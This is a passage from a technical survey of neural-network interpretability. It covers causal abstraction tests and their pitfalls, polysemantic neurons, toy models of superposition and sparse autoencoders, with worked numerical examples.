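The second task was indirect object identification. If a text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm works out whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task, but with non-linear maps the algorithm reached 100 per cent IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. These models break the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs in models the theorem doesn't cover.

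Simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed. The largest model began to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly tracked the model's accuracy. This suggests that training gradually puts the relevant information into a simpler form. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps, but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even these may have learned part of the task.

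A high IIA therefore means little unless we know which maps were allowed, and allowing a kind of map amounts to an assumption about how networks encode information. Researchers who use no map assume that variables occupy separate groups of neurons, and those who use rotations assume that variables occupy linear subspaces. Allowing every map requires no assumption, but then every algorithm passes. We can't use the test to establish how the network encodes information, because its result depends on what we already assume about that encoding. This is the strongest technical support so far for the claim that a level of description has logical priority. The choice of level still isn't arbitrary, because algorithms can fail the test once the maps are restricted.

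### Must the algorithm also explain?

In a direct reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem, which they regard as a stronger version of the philosophers' triviality arguments. They grant that, if any map is allowed, every such network implements every algorithm for its task, since an experimenter can use even a contrived map to work out exactly how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. People usually want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after further training, not just how one network behaves on a fixed list of inputs.

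Their example is a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. A contrived map gives us no reason to expect this, because someone would have to extend it by hand to cover arrows.

The obvious restriction is to require that a map work on inputs unlike those used to learn it. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names to learn a map and a different set to test it, the IIA was low. This requirement rules out maps that depend on particular inputs only if the new inputs are different enough, since the maps in the main experiments did generalise to new test examples. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite encouraging work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables with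 linear maps and used them to predict whether a model would answer correctly on variants of a task, such as a price comparison in an unfamiliar currency.

A failure to generalise is harder to interpret, because the map may have memorised its examples or the network may use a different method for the new inputs.

### What linear maps let through

Many studies already restrict maps to rotations or other linear functions, which blocks the construction in the theorem. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses rotations in arguing that the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition.

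Allowing only linear maps may rule out too much. Some small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence store each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size. The same line then holds information about several positions, so no rotation can separate the positions. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear map, though Sutter, Minder and colleagues thought the evidence favoured linearity less. An encoding can also look non-linear because researchers have chosen the wrong variable. Reading the board state from the Othello network seemed to need a non-linear probe until researchers described the pieces as the current player's and the opponent's.

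A more damaging objection is that linear maps still allow false results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes how such a map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a layer has two coordinates. The first is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and no later layer reads it. The second controls the verb, which is "are" if the coordinate is above zero and "is" otherwise. All the subjects are singular, so the second coordinate starts at −0.5.

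"The man" therefore gives (−1, −0.5), and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5). Suppose an experimenter treats the diagonal between the two axes as the variable and copies its value from the second sentence into the first. The state moves to (0, 0.5), and the network now predicts "are". Copying the value from the first sentence into the second gives (0, −1.5), and the network predicts "is". These results wrongly suggest that gender controls the number of the verb. The network uses only the second coordinate to choose the verb, but the swap changed both coordinates because the diagonal combines them.

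Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can do this whenever both directions exist and the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found such a feature for gender and verb number in a real model, Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates.

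Their second case is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed the feature. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens. An interpretability benchmark had suggested that a language model might do the same, in which case a swap that removes the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two-dimensional subspace it had found. The model's accuracy on additions fell from 99.1 per cent to 98.8, close to the 99.12 per cent average after removing random subspaces. This does not prove that the model never used the subspace, because it might have compensated for the loss, but the geometry also suggests that it did not. In ordinary agreement between subject and verb, inputs lie in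 the region of the subspace that produces their own answer. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

Swaps can create states the network never reaches, a kind of divergence that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines. Forbidding such swaps would exclude directions that are inactive in normal use. It would not exclude every parasite feature, because a swap can also produce a state that the network does reach, but from different inputs.

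### Is a simpler map a better one?

Another proposal is to penalise complicated maps. This would count against the eight-layer maps that worked on untrained language models and favour the simpler ones that worked after training. But it is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Researchers had the same dispute about probes and, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues note, never settled it. A comparison with random networks would help. If a map works on a trained network but is too simple to work on its untrained copy, that is at least evidence that the network learned something. However, a simplicity penalty would do little against parasite features, which need only a very simple map.

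Simplicity can also apply to the algorithm. A network might correctly judge whether two objects are the same, except for one pair of different objects that it treats as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, but under that algorithm the network's internal state is never wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm, without the exception, may explain more because it lets us say that the network misrepresents the pair and that this causes its wrong answer. If they are right, the best description will sometimes have a lower IIA than a rival.

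### Saying what a test has shown

None of these restrictions is enough on its own, so researchers also need to state what they assumed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers specify the quantity they are trying to measure, the interventions they allow, and which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. For the addition network, a careful claim might be that the network matched an algorithm that adds a and b first, on these inputs and with swaps in one linear subspace of this layer. The claim would also name any other algorithms that matched equally well.

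Joshi and colleagues distinguish claims about correlation, about the effects of interventions in general, and about what would have happened in one particular case. Suppose changing some activations makes a chatbot refuse requests. This shows that the change affects refusals under the conditions tested, but not that these activations are the mechanism of refusal or that the change would work against a new attempt to get round the chatbot's rules.

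Hu and colleagues suggest treating the level of description as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a variable in a subspace should check whether single neurons would explain the behaviour equally well, and one who finds it in a neuron should check whether the rest of the layer holds it too. They also distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does, since several accounts may predict the same result from one intervention. The useful experiments are those for which the accounts predict different results. In the carry example, the successful swap was consistent with both a real carry and a parasite feature, but removing the subspace should have harmed the model's addition only if the carry was real.

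Hu and colleagues also suggest looking for what stays the same when other things change. They cite studies in which a language model's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. In such cases, a description of the algorithm applies across versions of the model, even though the list of components differs between them.

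## Why did single neurons come to seem unreadable?

Researchers mostly studied neural networks one neuron at a time before they began testing them with rotations and subspaces. Neuroscientists had long studied brains the same way, placing an electrode next to a single cell and recording when it fired.

### Grandmother cells and population codes

In the 1950s, Horace Barlow found visual cells that respond to dots on a contrasting background, and David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells that respond to lines of a particular orientation and width. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, recount how such findings led to a standard model of vision, in which cells at early stages detect simple features and cells at later stages combine them, until a single cell represents a whole object or a friend's face.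 The extreme case is nicknamed the "grandmother cell", which fires only for one's grandmother.

In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported something close to this in the human brain. One cell fired for pictures of the actress Halle Berry as Catwoman, for drawings of her and for her written name, but not for other famous actors. The finding is contentious, and Feucht and Bau note in *Neuron Interpretation* (2024) that one of the researchers who reported it now doubts this line of work.

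The opposing idea is a population code, in which the information lies in the pattern across many cells. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example with sixteen items, made from four shapes and four colours. A brain could use sixteen cells, one for each item, or eight cells, four for shape and four for colour. It could also use just four cells, because four cells that are each on or off have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. In the four-cell code, each cell is on for eight of the sixteen items. Those eight may have nothing in common, so recording from one cell would reveal very little.

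Neuroscientists have since moved towards population codes, but the single-cell model remained dominant in research on the senses and inspired the convolutional networks that classify images. Researchers first tried to read neurons systematically in those networks.

### Finding out what excites a neuron

Much of this work used InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, with around 10,000 neurons. Each neuron is a detector that runs at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) chose this network because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", so the early results came from a favourable case.

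The simplest method is to run many images through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate a neuron, and look at the top few. If they all show dogs, the neuron may detect dogs or something that often appears with them, such as grass.

Researchers can avoid this problem by synthesising an image instead. In 2009, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues proposed looking for the input

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} h(x),$$

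where $h(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $\rho$ fixes the input's overall size. The search starts from random noise. At each step, a computer calculates how changing each pixel would affect the activation, then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it. Everything in the final image is there because it excited the neuron. Without further constraints, though, the search produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes several remedies, such as penalising fine detail, or shifting and rotating the image a little between steps so that only robust patterns survive.

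Images synthesised to excite a neuron and real images that excite it can each correct a misreading of the other. For one InceptionV1 neuron, the synthetic image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the researchers synthesised several images and pushed them to differ, some had no eyes, but all had fur. The real images that excited the neuron included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

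*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced researchers' visual judgement with a score for how well a neuron matches a concept. The method marks the parts of each image where a neuron's activation is unusually high for that neuron, and compares them with the parts that show a labelled concept. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area that either one covers. If the method marks 100 pixels, snow covers 80, and 60 pixels are in both, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. In a later study, removing a single "snow" neuron from a network that classifies scenes reduced the network's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent, which is evidence that the network used the neuron.

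The score also let researchers test whether single neurons match concepts better than random combinations of neurons do. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) concluded that single neurons were significantly more interpretable.

InceptionV1's curve detectors had better evidence behind them than any other type of neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested them with real and synthetic images, among other methods. When they rotated an image of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation started. They could read a method for detecting curves from the weights leading into the neurons, and later neurons used the results to detect circles and spirals. The researchers also wrote a set of weights by hand that largely reproduced the neurons' behaviour.

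### Asking a language model to explain

That much work is impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the process with GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 receives passages of text as a list of tokens, each with the neuron's activation beside it, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
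2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The description's score depends on how closely the predictions match the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of these, about 0.3 per cent, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), puts the share at about 1.7 per cent by the project's most generous measure.

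A neuron could score low because the explainer described it badly. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and scores rose when the explainer was a more capable model. Neurons with complicated behaviour were also harder to capture in a short description. But high scores were unreliable too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons activated on "all and only" the text that referred to the concept in their description, and found high error rates even for the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in. The true share of readable neurons could therefore be higher or lower than 0.3 per cent.

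Other methods had more success with language models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which Feucht and Bau discuss, Wes Gurnee and colleagues trained probes limited to a few neurons, or even one. They found single neurons in the middle layers that tracked properties such as whether text was Python code. In the early layers, they found neurons that responded to many unrelated phrases.

### Cat faces, car fronts and dogs

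Image networks had such neurons too. The best-known is unit 55 in a late layer of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The synthetic images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate elements, which suggests that the neuron isn't responding to some subtle visual property they share. *Feature Visualization* had already concluded from this neuron that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

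Olah and colleagues called neurons like this polysemantic. These neurons were a serious problem for anyone studying circuits, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can examine these separately.

A second discovery suggested that mixing features serves a purpose in the network. A neuron in one of InceptionV1's middle layers detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues expected to find another car detector in the next layer. Instead, the neuron's strongest connections seemed to spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Because the first neuron detected cars cleanly, difficulty telling cars from dogs couldn't explain the mixing. The researchers concluded that it saved space. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later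 layer can work out which one is present, so the network doesn't need to dedicate a neuron to cars. They called this superposition. It was a lot to conclude from one circuit, and Cammarata, who had found the circuit with Olah, rejected the interpretation in 2026.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated what they called neuron 221 in the language model BERT. The top sentences in a collection of questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. Those in one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with dates, and those in a collection of novels described people taking out objects such as a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have had a convincing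 explanation that failed on the others.

Other neurons behaved similarly, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions, and only 14 per cent of sets of randomly chosen sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the vector space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together, so they look alike even if the direction has no single meaning.

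These "neurons", however, were coordinates of BERT's final 768-number vector. Those coordinates do not form a privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect them to be more interpretable than random directions. In image networks, where neurons do form a privileged basis, *Feature Visualization* agrees with Bau and colleagues that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. The BERT study is therefore stronger evidence against relying on top examples from one dataset than against using neurons as units.

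Neurons can be better than random directions but worse than well-chosen ones. Klindt and colleagues tested this in a layer of 256 neurons from another image network. They scored each neuron by the visual similarity of the five images that activated it most, using an automatic measure that agreed moderately well with people's judgments. They then grouped the layer's activation vectors into 256 clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. These directions scored higher on average than the neurons. The comparison may favour clusters somewhat, since clustering already groups images with similar activations.

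### Three features in two dimensions

The superposition hypothesis offered a reason for all this. A network may have many more useful features to store than it has neurons. If each feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and its own direction $W_i$, the layer's activation vector is

$$h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + x_3W_3 + \dots$$

A later layer can estimate a feature's strength by taking the dot product $W_i \cdot h$, called a readout here. If the directions are all at right angles to each other, every readout is exact, but a two-dimensional layer has room for only two such directions.

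To fit three features into two dimensions, we can place them 120 degrees apart:

$$W_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad W_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad W_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

The dot product of any two of these is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two wrong values are called interference. Because they are negative, a ReLU sets them to zero and recovers the right answer.

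| Active features, each with strength 1 | Readouts | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active, the network correctly identifies them but halves their strengths. When all three are active, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if the features are rarely active together.

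Whether the triangle is worth using depends on how rarely the features are active. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability $p$, always with strength 1. The triangle's expected squared error is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. Storing two features perfectly and ignoring the third gives an expected error of $p$. When each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, the triangle's error is about 0.00015 and the alternative's is 0.01, which is 66 times larger. When each is active half the time, the triangle's error is 0.56 and the alternative's is 0.5, so dropping a feature is better.

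The ReLU is essential. For a network without one, Elhage and colleagues give an approximate loss which, if all features are equally important, is

$$\sum_i \left(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2.$$

The first sum penalises features that the network fails to store, and the second penalises interference. Dropping one feature adds 1 to the total. The triangle stores all three features, but its six interference terms of 0.25 add up to 1.5. Shortening the three vectors can reduce the total to 1 at best, so a linear network gains nothing from superposition.

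The example also shows why a coordinate can be polysemantic. The second coordinate of $h$ is 0.87 when the second feature is active and −0.87 when the third is. Rotating the triangle would not fix this, because three directions cannot all line up with two axes.

An $n$-dimensional space has at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with $n$. A network may not be able to use them all. If each feature is active in a fixed share of inputs, adding features also increases the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues argue that the number of features a layer can recover then grows only in proportion to its dimensions.

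### What the toy models did

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements on its own. In 2022, they trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Each feature was zero in most inputs and had a random strength between 0 and 1 in the rest. The researchers controlled how often features were active and how heavily errors in each one counted.

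With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active. When they were always active, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their interference is positive and a ReLU alone won't remove it. The network learned a negative offset $b$ that pushed these small errors below zero.

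The shift between arrangements was often abrupt. In a larger model, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average space per feature tended to stick at one dimension or half a dimension as the researchers made the features rarer. They also measured the share of a dimension that each feature had to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. In the triangle, this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. Individual features clustered at values that matched triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and other regular shapes.

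Features that often occurred together tended to get directions at right angles, while features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. This fits the original idea about cars and dogs, since interference between two features does little harm if they seldom appear in the same image.

These first models only stored features, and their hidden layers had no privileged basis. In another experiment, the researchers put a ReLU on each hidden neuron and trained the network to compute the absolute value of every feature. This can be done simply with two neurons per feature, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The network had 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 features this way, but it was given 100. When the features were always active, each neuron served a single feature. As they became rarer, some neurons became polysemantic, and when each feature was active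 in only 0.1 per cent of inputs, all of them did. So a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

Many neurons in the intermediate cases had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Their strongest activations would appear to reflect a single feature, while their weaker ones would reflect a mixture. This is another reason to distrust methods that rely only on the inputs that activate a neuron most.

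### From toy models to real ones

The experiments showed that superposition can arise through ordinary training, but not that it causes the polysemantic neurons in real networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspected that the neat geometry was partly a quirk of their toy models.

The main difference is that the researchers supplied the features, so they knew the network had five things to store in two dimensions. Nobody has a list of the features in InceptionV1 or GPT-2, so nobody could count them and check that there were more features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues listed a statistical test for superposition among the open questions.

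Their evidence that the toy models resembled real networks was indirect. For example, the theory predicts more superposition for rarer features, and InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, which detect rarer things. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can have other causes. In the two-neuron layer described earlier, with an easy and a hard property, both neurons responded to both properties even though the layer had no more features than dimensions.

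Even the definition of a feature was unsettled. Elhage and colleagues used a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. On this view, the neuron is still the natural unit of description, but it belongs to a larger, hypothetical network that the real one simulates.

The hypothesis nevertheless shaped the field for years. As late as 2025, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly) extended it from activations to the weights between features. The hypothesis also suggested two ways forward. The first was to train networks without superposition, for instance by penalising the total activation of the hidden layer. That worked in the toy models, but Elhage and colleagues expected it to make language models much worse, because so much of what these models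 learn is rare. The second was to leave the network unchanged and search its activations for more directions than it has neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this on a one-layer language model whose median neuron had scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability rubric.

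## How do sparse autoencoders describe activations as features?

The first way forward, training networks without superposition, did not give readable neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, and found that neurons could still be polysemantic. They explain why with an example of one on–off neuron and four equally common cues, each of which determines a different next token. If the neuron fires for one cue, the model predicts that cue's token perfectly but must give the other three tokens equal probability the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two cues, the model always gives two tokens equal probability, which lowers the loss to ln 2, or about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions.

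They therefore left the network alone and trained a second one, a sparse autoencoder, to find better units in its activations.

### From neurons to latents and back

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of latent activations $f$, usually a much longer list than $x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e).$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from the latents:

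$$\hat{x} = b_d + f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + f_3d_3 + \dots$$

Each latent has its own direction $d_i$ of length 1, and the list of these directions is called the dictionary. The matrix $W_e$ and the offset $b_e$ determine when each latent becomes active, and $b_d$ is another fixed offset.

Take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three directions:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.6,\ 0.8), \quad d_3 = (-0.6,\ -0.8).$$

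Suppose $b_d$ is (4, 2), the encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, and $b_e$ subtracts 0.2 from each result. If the neurons' activations are (1, 6), the calculation goes as follows:

1. Subtracting (4, 2) gives (−3, 4).
2. The dot products with the three directions are −3, 5 and −1.4.
3. Subtracting 0.2 gives −3.2, 4.8 and −1.6, and the ReLU turns these into 0, 4.8 and 0.
4. The decoder computes 4.8 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−2.88, 3.84) and adds (4, 2), which gives (1.12, 5.84).

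The autoencoder has described the state with one active latent and a small error.

Training adjusts the directions, weights and offsets to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over many activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. In the example, the squared error is 0.04. If λ is 0.4, the sparsity penalty is 0.4 × 4.8 = 1.92, and the loss is 1.96. A latent activation of 5 would reconstruct the vector exactly, but the loss would be 2, so the penalty makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the latent's activation.

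The penalty also determines which directions the autoencoder learns. A dictionary containing the neuron-aligned directions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) could rebuild the same vector, but it would need both, and its loss would be at least 2.72. Training will favour a latent along (−0.6, 0.8) if many vectors in the data point in that direction, and latents along the neuron axes if most of the vectors lie along those.

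The encoder does not always find the right latents. Adding 2 units of $d_1$ to 5 units of $d_2$ gives (−1, 4) before the offset. The dot product with $d_1$ is −1, so the first latent stays at zero and the encoder misses the 2 units of $d_1$. Stronger algorithms exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features the network cannot access. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the network at separating overlapping directions.

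### Dictionary size and sparsity

Researchers set the weight on the sparsity penalty, λ, and the number of latents before training. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active at a time but makes the reconstruction worse. A larger number of latents can include rarer features, but takes more compute to train and leaves more latents to examine.

The 2023 study used a network that had one layer with 512 neurons. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096. To see how much this dictionary missed, they replaced the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the network still predicted text. The reconstruction preserved 79 per cent of the improvement that the MLP layer provides. The largest dictionary, with a low sparsity penalty, preserved 94.5 per cent. The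 researchers regard such percentages as overestimates because the baseline is the network with the layer completely removed, which performs especially poorly.

Some latents, called dead latents, stop activating during training. The 2023 team periodically reset them to match activation vectors that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly, but 168 of the 4,096 latents still never activated on 100 million examples.

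A low loss does not guarantee good units. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder had worked but found none satisfactory, so they relied partly on judging by eye whether the latents made sense.

### How a latent gets its label

Training produces numbered latents without names, so someone has to work out what each one represents. Most papers call the latents "features", which assumes that each has captured a property the network encodes.

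The usual first step is to look at the text that activates the latent most strongly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe how they labelled one latent in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It activated on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in Python code, so it might have detected typing errors, or Python errors in particular. It activated on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs. The researchers labelled it "code error", though they suspect that other latents represent other kinds of error.

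The researchers then checked the latent's effect on the model's output. When they set the latent to a high value on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the result the code would have given without the mistake. Both effects fit the label, which they had based only on the inputs that activate the latent.

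A latent's strongest activations can be misleading, so careful studies also sample weaker ones. One latent in the 2023 study responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the latent. Arabic script accounts for 98 per cent of the strong activations but only 25 per cent of the weakest. A label can also correctly describe what activates a latent but be wrong about how much the latent covers. The Arabic latent misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix meaning "the", which activates a different latent. Similarly, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a latent that activates only on apostrophes, but not on all of them.

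Because a sparse autoencoder can have thousands or millions of latents, researchers have a language model write most of the labels, then test the labels by using them to predict activations. OpenAI used this method on GPT-2's neurons. In the 2023 study, Claude 2 read up to 49 examples for each latent. Researchers still have to judge which examples to show, how specific a label should be, and how good a prediction has to be.

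People also make mistakes when labelling latents. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how a model adds two-digit numbers, a task with few enough possible inputs to check them all. They had thought one latent meant "the sum ends in 5", but it actually meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Both labels fit the ordinary text they had looked at. They expect such errors to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal.

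### Latents against neurons in language models

In the 2023 study, one author compared latents with neurons by rating both without knowing which was which. The author scored 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons, with each sample covering part of the activation range of one latent or neuron. Samples could score up to 14 points, based on the rater's confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the effect on the output. The median sample from a latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which means that the rater could not form a hypothesis.

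This difference is very large, but it comes from one rater, who was on the team, and from a tiny model. The automated test found a smaller difference. Claude used its own descriptions to judge whether a latent or neuron would make a given token more likely, and was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Bricken and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on a copy of the network with shuffled weights. The shuffled network's latents had a higher median score than the real network's on the test of predicting activations. Many of the shuffled network's latents responded to a single token, which is easy to describe and predict. Human ratings favoured the real network, and descriptions of the shuffled network's latents were no better than chance at predicting effects on the output. A high automated score for predicting a latent's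 activations is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything. Accurate predictions of a latent's effects on the output are better evidence, especially since the autoencoder isn't trained on those effects.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large model. They used activations from the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, and trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 2 per cent of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary and 65 per cent in the largest.

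To check that the latents did not just duplicate individual neurons, the researchers compared a sample of them with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82 per cent of the latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. In automated tests, randomly chosen latents were also significantly easier to explain than randomly chosen neurons.

In the best-known result, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge activated on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers set this latent to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. In another demonstration, they set a latent for addition to five times its normal maximum while the model processed code that multiplied 1 by 2. The model gave 3 as the result and described the function as returning a sum.

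These demonstrations show that the directions affect behaviour in ways that match their labels. But the demonstrations use values far outside the normal range, and the researchers chose latents that were easy to interpret. The evidence for the addition latent is stronger because it was also among the ten latents that contributed most to the answer when the model ran code that did involve addition.

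Much stronger models have replaced Claude 3 Sonnet, so these results are now of historical interest, but researchers still use sparse autoencoders. For example, *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses them to study how a multilingual model commits to a language.

### A test with 481 people

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison by independent raters, using image networks. The study recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 392 completed them successfully. Each participant saw either neurons or directions from a learned dictionary.

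In each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right that strongly activated the neuron or direction, and nine on the left that did not. The participant then chose which of two new images belonged with those on the right. This choice should be easy if the activating images share a clear pattern.

The researchers built the dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorisation rather than sparse autoencoders. Both methods rebuild activations as a weighted sum of directions, but non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers in the weights or the directions. The researchers preferred it partly because activations are never negative after a ReLU.

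| Experiment | Network | Correct with dictionary directions | Correct with neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Second, with a control for subject matter | ResNet50 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| Third, with the same control | VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% |

The control was necessary because participants could sometimes succeed without seeing the pattern. For instance, if all the images on the left were monkeys, they could reject the new image of a monkey. In the later experiments, the researchers matched what the two sets of images showed as well as they could, though they think this only partly solved the problem.

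All three differences were statistically significant, but they are much smaller than the gap in the 2023 ratings. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the neurons were still fairly readable. The tasks and networks were different, and this task required people only to recognise a shared pattern, not to describe it. The researchers also learned just ten directions at a time, from the 300 images that most activated a given neuron, so the results may not apply to a dictionary learned for a whole layer.

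The choice of units also affected which network seemed easier to interpret. ResNet50 scored significantly higher than VGG16 with dictionary directions, but there was no significant difference with neurons.

### Following a computation with transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations, but not how the network computes the next layer's activations from them. A latent in one layer affects latents in later layers partly through MLP neurons, and because these neurons are nonlinear, each one's response to the latent depends on its other inputs.

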